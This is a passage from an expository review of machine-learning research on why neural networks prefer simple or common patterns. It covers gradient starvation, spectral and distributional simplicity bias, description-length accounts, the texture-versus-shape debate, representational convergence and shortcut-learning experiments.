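where z_j* is the response to feature j at the end of training and s_i is the strength of feature i. They prove that this happens in a two-class problem when two features are linked through the same examples and i is the stronger one. The proof treats the output as a linear function of the weights, which is a good approximation for extremely wide networks whose weights barely move during training.

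They also found the effect in an ordinary ReLU network with 500 hidden units, which had to separate two interlocking groups of points on a plane. When horizontal position was just enough to separate the groups, the network ignored vertical position. When the points were shifted slightly so that horizontal position was no longer enough, the network used both. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and adding several standard penalties didn't make the network use vertical position in the first arrangement.

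If starvation is the cause, preserving the gradient should change which features the network relies on. Pezeshki and colleagues did this by adding a penalty for large outputs, a method they call *spectral decoupling*. The penalty keeps the network from becoming so confident in one feature that the gradient is too small to learn others. They tested it on the task of classifying whether handwritten digits, coloured red or green, were below 5. Colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the test. A normally trained network classified 23.7% of the test images correctly. The penalty raised accuracy to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits.

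The penalised network had still learned colour. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits, leaving only colour, its accuracy was as low as the normal network's, at 9.4%. But the penalised network was much less confident, so when a digit was present, its shape could outweigh the colour.

This is good evidence that the penalty changes which features the network relies on, but weaker evidence that the order of learning caused the original preference. A quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong, so reading every digit correctly would have matched only 75% of them. Colour predicted those labels better, so a network might have preferred it even if both features had been equally easy to learn. The experimenters also used the test images to choose the strength of the penalty.

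Another of their tests used photographs of celebrities, sorted into blond and dark-haired. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. A normally trained network got 94.6% right on average but only 40.4% for blond men, its worst group. A version of the penalty raised the worst group's accuracy to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%. This version had four settings to tune, so it is less simple than the original penalty.

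If the strong feature still works on new data, starvation of the weaker ones does no harm, and Pezeshki and colleagues suspect that it helps to prevent overfitting.

### Slow waves before fast ones

Spectral bias is another difference in learning speed. If the correct output is a slow wave with a fast ripple on top, a network typically learns the wave before the ripple.

This happens because a change in the weights that raises the output for one input usually raises it for similar inputs too. Neighbouring inputs mostly need the same correction in a slow wave, so their gradients add up, but in a fast wave they often need opposite corrections, which partly cancel out. Pezeshki and colleagues, reviewing earlier theory, point out that learning in very wide networks splits into separate components that don't affect each other. With squared error, the error in each component shrinks exponentially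 at its own rate. If the rate is 1 for a slow wave and 0.01 for a fast one, then at t = 5 less than 1% of the slow wave's error remains, and about 95% of the fast wave's.

Plateaus and tiny starting weights aren't necessary here. But speed alone again affects the result only if training stops before the network has fitted the fast waves. Stopping early produces a smoother function, while training for long enough can fit the fast waves too, including any noise in them.

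A similar sequence may occur in OpenFold, a more practical system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model's predictions early in training looked roughly like the final ones flattened into fewer dimensions, as if it were learning the dimensions of space one after another. This reminds the researchers of simplicity bias, but they consider it unclear which existing theories, if any, would have predicted it.

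### Averages before shapes

One can also rank patterns by how many parts of the input they involve. The simplest statistic of a set of pictures is the average brightness at each pixel. Covariance comes next and describes how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once and carry much of the information about shape.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that networks first classify images by means and covariances and only later use higher-order statistics. This *distributional simplicity bias* concerns the data, unlike spectral bias, which concerns the function the network computes. They derived it for a single artificial neuron and observed it in convolutional networks and transformers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. It also occurred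 in networks already trained on ImageNet, so it doesn't seem to depend on starting from random weights.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, give a rough mathematical reason why networks might learn simpler statistics first. The average loss can be written as a sum of terms, one for each order of statistic, and the term of order k contains the factor 1/k!. The factor is 1/2 for pairs, 1/6 for triples and 1/24 for groups of four, so the higher terms should matter little at the start. The argument assumes that the loss function is smooth, which isn't strictly true of ReLU networks, and it doesn't prove that the terms must become important in order.

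Their experiments are more convincing. They trained networks on real images and tested them during training on two kinds of altered ones:

- They changed images of one class so that their simple statistics matched another class. In one example, a photograph of a Pekinese dog took on the range of pixel values found in goldfish pictures. The fur became slightly reddish, but the picture was still obviously a dog. In the tests that changed pixel values in this way, networks tended to assign the altered images to the new class between about 16 and 4,000 training steps. The effect was strongest at about 500 steps.
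- They generated artificial images that had the means and covariances of a class but were otherwise as random as possible. The ones based on CIFAR-10 looked nothing like aeroplanes or cats to a person. Networks could nevertheless classify them early in training, then lost this ability as they began to depend on more complex statistics.

The second result is some evidence against the view that systems keep preferring the pattern they learn first. These networks learned the simple statistics first, but didn't keep classifying images by those statistics alone.

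### Word frequencies, then word pairs

Language models go through a comparable sequence. They first learn how often each word occurs, which is the simplest pattern in a text, then pairs of words, and then longer sequences. A model that had learned only single-word frequencies would predict "the" almost everywhere. One that had learned word pairs might predict "office" after "dentist's", and one that had learned longer sequences might predict "chair" after "sat in the dentist's".

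Belrose and colleagues proved that the frequencies of words and word sequences play the same role in text as means and covariances do in images. If each word, or piece of a word, is represented by a list of zeros with a single 1, these frequencies are exactly the statistics of those lists. They then tested Pythia, a set of language models with saved copies from many points in training, on artificial text with realistic frequencies of single words or pairs but no further structure. The models' loss on this text fell at first and then rose, as it had with the artificial images. Later it fell again, to an even lower level. Belrose and colleagues attribute this second fall to *in-context learning*, in which a model adapts to the text it has been given. A model that has stopped relying on simple frequencies can apparently use them again when the text has no further structure.

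In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende and colleagues (2024) tested longer-range structure by making artificial copies of a collection of Wikipedia articles, each preserving the interactions among words only up to a certain order. They found that transformers learned lower-order interactions before higher-order ones.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) provide the broadest evidence in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They took 1,418 saved copies of models, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion weights, and compared their predictions on sentences absent from their training data with word frequencies in that data. The predictions correlated best with the frequencies of single words at first, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences of up to five words. As each new correlation rose,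 the earlier ones declined, and they declined further in larger models.

Michaelov and colleagues also trained transformers and two quite different architectures, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order. From the 80th training step on, the predictions of all these models correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher. The early order of learning therefore doesn't seem to depend much on which of these architectures is used, although the shared training set and method could both contribute to the similarity.

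These correlations don't establish that the models count words and pairs, because frequent words are more likely to come next, and any good predictor will agree with the frequencies to some extent. Chang and Bergen, whose work Biderman and colleagues cite, provide some more direct evidence. They found a small part of the network that computes word-pair predictions and forms early in training.

Facts take longer to learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports that models go through a long plateau while learning facts, and that this plateau depends on how often different people, places and other entities appear in the training text.

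### How far the early patterns persist

The clearest mathematical results assume small starting weights. If u₀ in the canary example is 0.1 instead of 0.001, the halfway times are 0.46 and 1.10, and the network starts with 10% of the weaker pattern. It still learns the stronger pattern faster, but there is no longer a plateau between the two. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, moderately larger starting weights similarly blurred the stages but preserved the general progression from simple to complex. They don't expect networks with large random starting weights to move from saddle to saddle at all.

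These theories also assume data that are more orderly than real data. The canary model assumes uncorrelated inputs, but real images and sentences have correlated ones. It also takes the strength of each pattern as given, although the hard part in practice is often explaining why one feature is stronger than another.

Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, help explain why odd-or-even rules are hard to learn despite their short description. They studied a version in which only a few bits in a long string count, and the network must find out which. A small network can represent the rule once those bits are known. But knowing only some of them gives no information about the answer, so gradient descent has very little to guide it. In their idealised model, if four bits matter and the variety of hidden units stays the same, doubling the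 string's length requires roughly eight times as many examples. They also cite earlier work in which networks made gradual progress on such rules while their accuracy stayed flat, so a network may still be learning during a plateau.

Early learning can still leave lasting traces. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) discusses evidence that the simple functions a language model learns early can keep influencing it after training, and that reducing this early bias has long-term effects. Biderman and colleagues describe units in image networks that respond only to a single class. These units turned out to reduce accuracy, although researchers first thought they were meaningful parts of the network. Later work traced them to the early stages of training.

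An early pattern seems to last if it leaves no errors for later learning to correct. Word frequencies alone predict text badly, and the remaining errors push a language model to learn more. Colour alone classifies the red circles and blue squares without error. The most direct test is to reverse the order by pretraining a network on the feature it normally learns more slowly.

The training data may also be a more basic explanation than the order of learning. In the linear network, the strength of each pattern comes from the data. Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may favour whatever occurs most often in their training data, where simple statistics and slow waves happen to be common.

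## The view that the data decide

The data-based explanation applies to more than the canary network. It holds that networks prefer patterns that are frequent in their data, predict the answer well, and make the data easy to compress. If so, changing the data should change the preference even when the architecture and training method stay the same.

There is some evidence for this in language models. Biderman and colleagues review research showing that a model generally has to see a passage repeatedly before it can reproduce it word for word. They also describe experiments by Qin and colleagues, who varied the complexity of the syntax in the training text. The mix of sentences determined whether the models learned hierarchical rules of grammar or surface shortcuts. (A model with a hierarchical rule makes a verb agree with its subject, for example, while a shortcut might make it agree with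 the nearest noun.)

But networks can exaggerate imbalances between groups in their training data, not just copy them. Hall and colleagues saw this in classifiers, mainly when an example's group was easier to recognise than its correct category. An explanation based on data therefore has to account for both how useful a pattern is and how hard it is to extract.

### Description length

The *minimum description length* principle, which Rissanen proposed in 1978, is one way to do this. As *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains, it treats learning as compression. Suppose one person has a set of pictures with labels and wants to send the labels to someone who has only the pictures. She can send every label separately, or she can first send a model that predicts the labels and then only the information that the model leaves uncertain. If the model gives the correct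 label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.15 bits when it is 90% and 3.3 bits when it is 10%. The *description length* is the number of bits needed to state the model plus the number needed to state the data given that model. The best model minimizes this total.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use this principle to predict which feature a network will rely on. Their hypothesis is that a network acts as if it minimised

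L + N × D

where L is the number of bits in the model, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of excess bits per example, compared with a perfect model. (Some labels may be random, but that randomness costs every model the same, so it drops out of the comparison.) The learner pays L once and D for every example. A crude, cheap rule therefore wins when there is little data, and an accurate, complicated one wins when there is a lot.

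One of their examples is sorting photographs into water birds and land birds. A learner could use a shortcut, such as water in the background. It could use a more robust rule based on the bird's body. Or it could combine every available cue, including subtle signs of where someone took the photograph. The costs below are invented:

- The shortcut costs 200 bits, with 0.30 excess bits per example.
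- The robust rule costs 2,000 bits, with 0.05 excess bits per example.
- The rule that uses every cue costs 10,000 bits, with no excess.

| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Every cue | Preferred rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 2,050 | 10,000 | Shortcut |
| 7,200 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 10,000 | Tie: shortcut and robust rule |
| 50,000 | 15,200 | 4,500 | 10,000 | Robust rule |
| 160,000 | 48,200 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Tie: robust rule and every cue |
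| 500,000 | 150,200 | 27,000 | 10,000 | Every cue |

The preference shifts from one rule to the next at

N = (difference in L) / (difference in D)

which is 1,800 / 0.25 = 7,200 for the switch to the robust rule, and 8,000 / 0.05 = 160,000 for the switch to every cue. More data of the same kind therefore makes this learner more robust up to a point, and may make it less robust after that, because some of the extra cues may stop working in new places.

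Changing the mix of data moves the switching points. If the training set included more water birds on land, the shortcut would make more mistakes. If this raised the excess bits it requires from 0.30 to 0.55, the first switching point would fall by half, to 3,600 examples.

When two rules predict the training labels equally well, as with the red circles and blue squares, the difference in D is zero and the learner never switches. It uses the rule with the smaller L however many pictures there are, and the pictures alone don't determine which rule that is.

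### Measuring the cost of a rule

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* describes a gap between the theory of description length and the measures that researchers can apply to neural networks. Marty and colleagues estimate L from how quickly a network learns, using *prequential coding*. The network predicts each new label after training on all the earlier ones. Its first predictions are poor, and the extra bits it uses before reaching its final performance are counted as the model's description length. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network uses 1 bit per label for the first 100 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 400, and 0.1 bits from then on. The extra bits total 100 × 0.9 + 400 × 0.4 = 250.

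On this measure, a rule is "simple" if the network can learn it from few examples, which risks making the theory true by definition. But Marty and colleagues measured each feature's simplicity on separate data, after shuffling the other features to remove their information about the label. They then used these measurements to predict how much data a network would need to switch between competing features, and this prediction could have failed. Measured this way, L depends on the architecture, the optimiser and the starting weights, so the theory doesn't attribute preferences to the data alone.

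### The coloured-digit experiment

Marty and colleagues trained small ReLU networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or at least 5. They varied the size of the training set and tested which features each network relied on.

Researchers tested whether networks abandon a shortcut by training them on data in which the digit always predicted the label and colour predicted it correctly 75% of the time. A rule that uses only colour has an excess loss of about 0.81 bits per example, but it is easy to learn. Networks relied on colour when they had little training data and on the digit when they had more.

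They also tested whether more data can make a network less robust. They flipped 15% of the labels, so that the digit predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time, and divided the pictures into two equal groups with opposite colour codes. Red meant "at least 5" in one group and "below 5" in the other, so colour alone was useless. But the rightmost column of pixels held a watermark that identified the group, and a network that recognised the watermark could work out the label exactly from the colour. Recognising the watermark required memorising 100 random patterns. Networks relied on the digit most when the training set was of intermediate size, then switched to the watermark as the data increased.

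Marty and colleagues repeated the experiment, varying the reliability of the features and the number of watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, and their values were also close. Networks stopped using a feature sooner when it was less reliable, and they switched away from the digit later when there were more watermarks to memorise.

The theory was less accurate about the switch itself. It predicts a sudden change, because each candidate rule uses a separate set of features, but the networks switched gradually and used a mixture in between. It's also unclear how well the calculation would work for real tasks, which often have many features that each help a little. The calculation takes a lot of computation, because each estimate of L requires training many networks from scratch, so the experiment used small networks and simple pictures.

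Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the number of bits needed to describe complex rules, because a pretrained network has already learned much of the structure they depend on. In the invented bird example, if pretraining reduced the robust rule from 2,000 bits to 650, the learner would switch to it at 1,800 examples instead of 7,200.

Compression may also be closely related to the order of learning. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, analyses how training on one example changes a network's response to another, and argues that networks learn simpler, more structured mappings faster. One plausible reason is that a structured mapping reuses its parts, so that practice on one example helps with many others. If description length and speed of learning are two measurements of much the same thing, the data-based explanation doesn't really compete with the one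 based on the order of learning. (Some theories of curiosity also use compression, treating progress in compressing as a reward.)

### Texture and shape

The best-known dispute about what vision networks prefer concerns texture and shape. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in the texture of clocks. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually named the object that matched the texture, while people usually named the one that matched the shape. The standard score for this test, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) defines it, is

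shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The score excludes every picture for which the network gives neither the shape answer nor the texture answer. If a network gave the shape answer for 60 pictures, the texture answer for 40 and some other answer for 900, it would have a shape bias of 60%, although it had recognised very little.

Many researchers took the result to mean that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith challenged this in 2020. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hermann and colleagues found the bias came mainly from the training objective and from *augmentation*, which means altering the training images at random. For example, blurring the images increased shape bias more than changing the architecture did. This makes sense in terms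 of description length, because blurring removes fine detail but leaves most outlines visible, so a rule based on texture makes more mistakes and its excess description length rises. But the training objective isn't part of the data, so the result only partly supports the data-based explanation.

Burgert and colleagues also criticise the mixed pictures. The "texture" often includes colours and pieces of outline, and it fills the background as well as the object, so more of the picture supports the texture answer. People in the original study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

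Their own experiment removed one feature at a time from 800 ordinary photographs. They cut pictures into a 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, and removed colour. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept:

| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Smoothed | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
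| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, transformer version | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet50 is a common convolutional network. With basic training, it did much worse than people when experimenters shuffled small pieces, which suggests that it relied on local parts of the outline. Shuffling hurt the same architecture far less after modern training, which uses stronger augmentation, among other changes.

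Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet50 with the same basic recipe on three kinds of image, using five datasets for each. Disrupting shape did the most harm to networks that classified everyday photographs. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. These differences match what is informative in each kind of image. Colour helps to diagnose a skin condition, for example, and a field of crops has a characteristic texture but no particular outline. This is good evidence that the data affect the preference, although the same smoothing filter might destroy more useful information in a satellite image than in a picture of a dog.

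Researchers still disagree about whether ImageNet networks rely more on texture or on shape. Jiang and colleagues used matched levels of blurring and warping to show that the ranking of texture and shape can reverse when the strength of the disruption changes. The claim that convolutional networks have a fixed preference for texture looks much weaker than it did in 2019.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

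If the data determine which patterns a model prefers, models that learn about the same world should become similar, even if their architectures differ. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version of this claim, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. It holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from pictures and another from text.

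Their main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. For each item, the researchers listed the ten other items that each model represented most similarly to it, and counted how many appeared on both lists. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 1%. The actual overlap was higher, and it was greater for more capable language models. It was still fairly low, at 13.5% for one pair of models that later critics tested.

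Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger models can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Some similarity scores give unrelated representations a value above zero, and this value rises with the number of units in each layer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer models allow 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score by luck.

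To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the highest score, and repeated this many times. The threshold is a score that shuffled captions would exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is then

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. An observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

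*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) is a score based on the similarities between all pairs of items. After the correction, its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the overlap between nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

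The correction may have removed a real trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the threshold for the best pair of layers can rise with model size, so the correction subtracts more from larger models. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the correction did not reverse the trend. They consider global convergence an open question.

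Another criticism is that the test used too few pictures to detect fine differences between models. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be almost any other vehicle, so two models can agree because the set contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with a much larger pool. The vision model could then match a car with others in the same pose, while the language model matched its caption with captions about the same model of car. With 15 million items, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. This is still far above chance, but truly shared representations should agree at every level of detail. Pairs of models of the same type, such as two vision models, didn't show this decline. Better language models had tended to match vision models more closely, but this trend levelled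 off among recent ones.

Koepke and colleagues found that the agreement stayed fairly stable as the pool grew if they always took the nearest 1% of it as neighbours. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Shi and colleagues likewise attribute at least part of the decline to the finer scale of the comparison.

Models may also agree on relationships between items without agreeing on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) connected all the items using the set of links with the smallest total length. More capable models increasingly agreed on which items to link, even after the statistical correction, but much less on the lengths of the links. The paper treats this as evidence of global agreement. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links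 joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the measure mostly repeats the local one.

Even real similarity need not come from the data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 for untrained language models, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so architecture alone can produce a great deal of similarity. The comparison isn't clean, because model size can inflate scores like CKA, and random networks that receive the same text may pass on some of its structure. But a high score still isn't enough to establish that learning made models alike.

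According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the evidence that representations converge is overwhelming, but there is no consensus on what they converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that models could agree because they have learned the same accidental correlations, so their agreement doesn't show that they represent one underlying reality.

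It matters less here whether models converge on reality or on regularities in what people put on the internet, because either would support the data-based explanation of why networks prefer some patterns. A bigger limitation is that these studies measure which items a model represents as similar, not which features it relies on or what it would choose. Whether models agree about which images are beautiful is a separate question.

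### Common patterns and simple patterns

The influence of data also raises a doubt about whether networks have a simplicity bias of their own. If networks just favour whatever is common in their data, as Biderman and colleagues suggested in June 2026, the simplicity might come from nature or from the way people collect data. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so slow waves account for most of the variation. A network could then learn slow waves before fast ones without any built-in preference for them.

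Frequency can't explain everything that researchers call simplicity bias. The seven-input networks favoured simple functions even with random weights, before any training on data. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment, each colour occurred exactly as often as its matching shape, yet the networks represented colour more strongly.

One could reply that colour is more common *within* each picture, since every pixel of a red circle is red, but only the pixels near its edge show that it is a circle. That may be right, but then "common" needs a definition as much as "simple" does, because counting over whole pictures and counting over pixels give different results. To clearly separate a preference for common patterns from a preference for simple ones, researchers would need artificial data in which complicated patterns occur more often than simple ones.

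## Experiments that separate architecture, training and data

Experimenters who build their own data can change the network while holding the data fixed, or change one property of the data while holding the network fixed. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) did both in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* to separate a feature's predictivity (how reliable it is) from its availability (how easy it is to extract). Earlier work often mixed the two. For example, the "strength" of a feature in the theory of gradient starvation depends on both.

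### Two hidden features with separate controls

Each training example belonged to one of two classes and started as two hidden numbers. The sign of one number, the *core* feature, matched the class 90% of the time. The sign of the other, the potential shortcut, matched it no more often than that. The experimenters multiplied each number by an *amplification*, spread the result over 100 inputs in a fixed random pattern, and added the two patterns together. By adjusting the amplification, they could change a feature's availability without changing its predictivity. The networks trained on 3,200 examples.

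Amplifying the shortcut adds no information, because anyone who knows how the experimenters made the inputs can divide the shortcut by its amplification to recover the original. The optimal classifier therefore makes the same decisions at every level of amplification, which makes it a useful baseline.

To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues tested each network on 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two features. Let A_s be the share of answers that match the sign of the shortcut, and A_c the share that match the sign of the core feature. If neither share is below a half, their measure amounts to

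reliance = 2 × (A_s − A_c)

which is 1 for a network that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. The *shortcut bias* is the reliance beyond that of the optimal classifier:

shortcut bias = network's reliance − optimal classifier's reliance

Subtracting the optimal classifier's reliance makes a large difference. Suppose the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.90. The core feature alone gives 90% accuracy, and the best use of both gives about 90.7%. The optimal classifier therefore relies much more on the core feature, and its shortcut reliance is about −0.67. A network that relied equally on both features would have a reliance of 0, and so a shortcut bias of 0.67.

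When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, the networks relied more on the amplified one. They also showed a shortcut bias when the shortcut's predictivity was only 0.85 and it was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. Hermann and colleagues conclude that availability can override predictivity. One network they plot had a shortcut bias of 0.53. If the features were equally predictive, a bias of that size would mean that the network relied mainly on the shortcut. With predictivities of 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.90 for the core feature, it would mean that the network still relied slightly more on the core feature, though much less than it should.

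They then kept the data fixed and changed the network. At the same settings of 64, 0.85 and 0.90, deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias. In another test, the two features were equally predictive and the amplification ratio was 32. Linear networks were relatively unbiased, while networks with ReLU or tanh units and the same starting weights had a larger bias. A single hidden layer of such units was enough to produce a bias.

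The second set of results supports the architectural view, since only the architecture differed. It also shows that "networks prefer simple rules" is too vague an explanation. The core rule and the shortcut rule have the same form, so their program lengths are nearly the same. But the shortcut rule is simpler when measured by sensitivity, because amplification moves the two classes further apart and a small change to the input is less likely to flip the answer.

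### Larger objects and smaller backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with pictures, using ResNet-18, a convolutional network with residual connections. Each picture contained a circle and a square, and the two hidden numbers set their colours. The circle was the shortcut, and making it larger made it more available. When the two shapes were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's relative size. At an availability ratio of 4, the network had a shortcut bias even when the circle was less predictive than the square.

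This supports the idea that colour has an advantage over shape because colour fills the whole object. It may also explain why networks often rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more of a photograph than the object does.

To test this on more realistic pictures, the researchers trained ResNet-18 to sort water birds from land birds. The bird's appearance had a predictivity of 0.99, and they varied how well the background predicted the answer. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures with misleading backgrounds fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. It improved when the researchers enlarged the bird, deleted patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

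These experiments hold the architecture and training method fixed, so they support the data-based view. But "data" has to include how a feature appears in each example as well as how often it occurs with the right answer.

### The neural tangent kernel account

Spectral bias arises because a training step that improves a network's output for one input also changes its outputs for others. The *neural tangent kernel* measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output for another. In an extremely wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so researchers can calculate what the network will learn without training it.

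Hermann and colleagues used this method to explain why linear networks and ReLU networks behave differently. They calculated how the function learned by a two-layer network would change if someone slightly rescaled one of the features. In their linear case, rescaling either feature makes all the outputs larger or smaller together and leaves the shape of the function alone. Neither feature has an advantage. The function that a ReLU network learns is a mixture of two parts, and rescaling a feature changes the mixture. The ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

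a × μ

where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, which rises with predictivity. A predictivity of 0.90 corresponds to a μ of about 1.28, and 0.85 to about 1.04. By this rule, the less predictive feature wins if its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the other. If the features are equally predictive, the more available one always wins.

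The calculation has serious limits. It replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation, and it assumes that examples in the same class barely vary. The two sensitivities first differ at the ninth derivative, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, extend the kernel account to data in which most examples contain the shortcut and a minority contradict it. They argue that the variation within each group is important. In a linear network trained with squared error, if the groups' averages lie in unrelated directions, the weight on the feature that identifies a group has size

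πm / (σ² + πm²)

where π is the group's share of the data, m is the distance of its average from zero, and σ² is the average variance within groups. Suppose m is 1, one group makes up 45% of the data, and another makes up 5%. If σ² is 1, the weights are about 0.31 and 0.05, so the larger group has more than six times as much influence. If σ² is 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.980, and group size hardly matters. Lim and colleagues found a similar effect in a small ReLU network, whose decision boundary tilted towards the larger groups only when the examples within them were spread out.

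So even linear networks can favour a shortcut, although Hermann and colleagues found them relatively unbiased. The two results are probably compatible. The formula gives the linear function that best fits the training distribution, so the extra weight on the larger group is largely a sensible response to the data. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal reliance. A linear network could therefore rely heavily on a common shortcut and still have little shortcut bias.

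Lim and colleagues show that shortcuts can dominate the decision boundary even when a penalty prevents the network from becoming too confident. Gradient starvation therefore can't be the only reason that networks rely on shortcuts.

### The joined digit-and-object images

In the experiments so far, networks usually use both features to some extent. Shah and colleagues built a more extreme case in 2020, which *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) describes and extends. Each image joined a handwritten 0 to a small photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a small photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class.

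Shah and colleagues swapped one half of each image and left the other as it was. The networks changed their answers when the digit was replaced with one from the other class, but not when the car was replaced with a truck. The researchers also tried larger networks, standard penalties, training on deliberately altered images, and combining several networks, but none of these made the networks use the photographs.

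Yunis asked whether a network would learn the ignored half if training blocked its usual solution. His method, applied to a network with four layers, works as follows:

1. Train the network normally until it converges.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the three strongest directions in each layer's weight matrix.
3. Restart from new random weights, and remove from every update any part that lies along those directions.
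4. Repeat, adding three more blocked directions per layer after each round.

In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer were digit detectors. Swapping the digits caused errors on nearly 100% of the images, and swapping the photographs made no difference. In later rounds, the first layer picked up increasingly fine details of the digits and eventually began to respond to the photographs. By then, swapping the photographs caused errors on more than 60% of the images, and swapping the digits caused errors on less than 50%.

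The network and the images were the same in every round, so the network had always been able to learn something about cars and trucks. This favours the view that training selects one of several solutions that the architecture and data both allow. But the method did more than remove a preference, because it made the digits progressively harder to use, which amounts to reducing their availability. Errors on new images also rose as the network relied more on the photographs.

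The method also failed on larger image networks. Yunis combined the networks from successive rounds and tested their internal features on a related task with unfamiliar data. Accuracy was 30.4%, compared with 29.8% for a combination of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. He suggests that a large network can satisfy the restriction by storing the same information along different directions. Without a method that works on large networks, it is hard to know how often they ignore useful features for the same reason as the small one.

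### Reversing the order of learning

In most of these experiments, the feature the network ends up preferring is also the one it learns first. When Lampinen and colleagues reversed the order by teaching the hard four-bit rule first, the gap in representation narrowed but didn't close, so the features themselves matter too.

Part of the remaining gap arises because a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y is true" as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". The two methods need different intermediate results, and a measure based only on the final answer misses the activity devoted to them. An easy feature that copies one input bit has no intermediate results.

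To include this activity, Lampinen and colleagues labeled each of the 16 possible patterns of the four bits separately and measured how much variation the labels explained together. The gap was still large when a network learned both features at once. It vanished when the network learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature had a slight advantage. Removing the gap took both the new measure and the change in learning order. The measure favors the hard feature, though, because it also counts activity that reflects the four bits without helping to compute the rule.

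Other versions of the experiment changed the data or the network:

- A feature that was present in 10% of examples explained less of the variation than an equally difficult one that was present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the common feature effectively receives more updates, so the network learns it earlier. Here the data probably act through the order of learning.
- Deeper networks had a larger gap between easy and hard features. Width made little difference, and the pattern was similar with ReLU and tanh units.
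- Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had different effects with different optimisers. With plain gradient descent the easy feature stayed ahead. With *Adam*, a popular optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, moderate dropout gave the hard feature a slight lead by the end of training.

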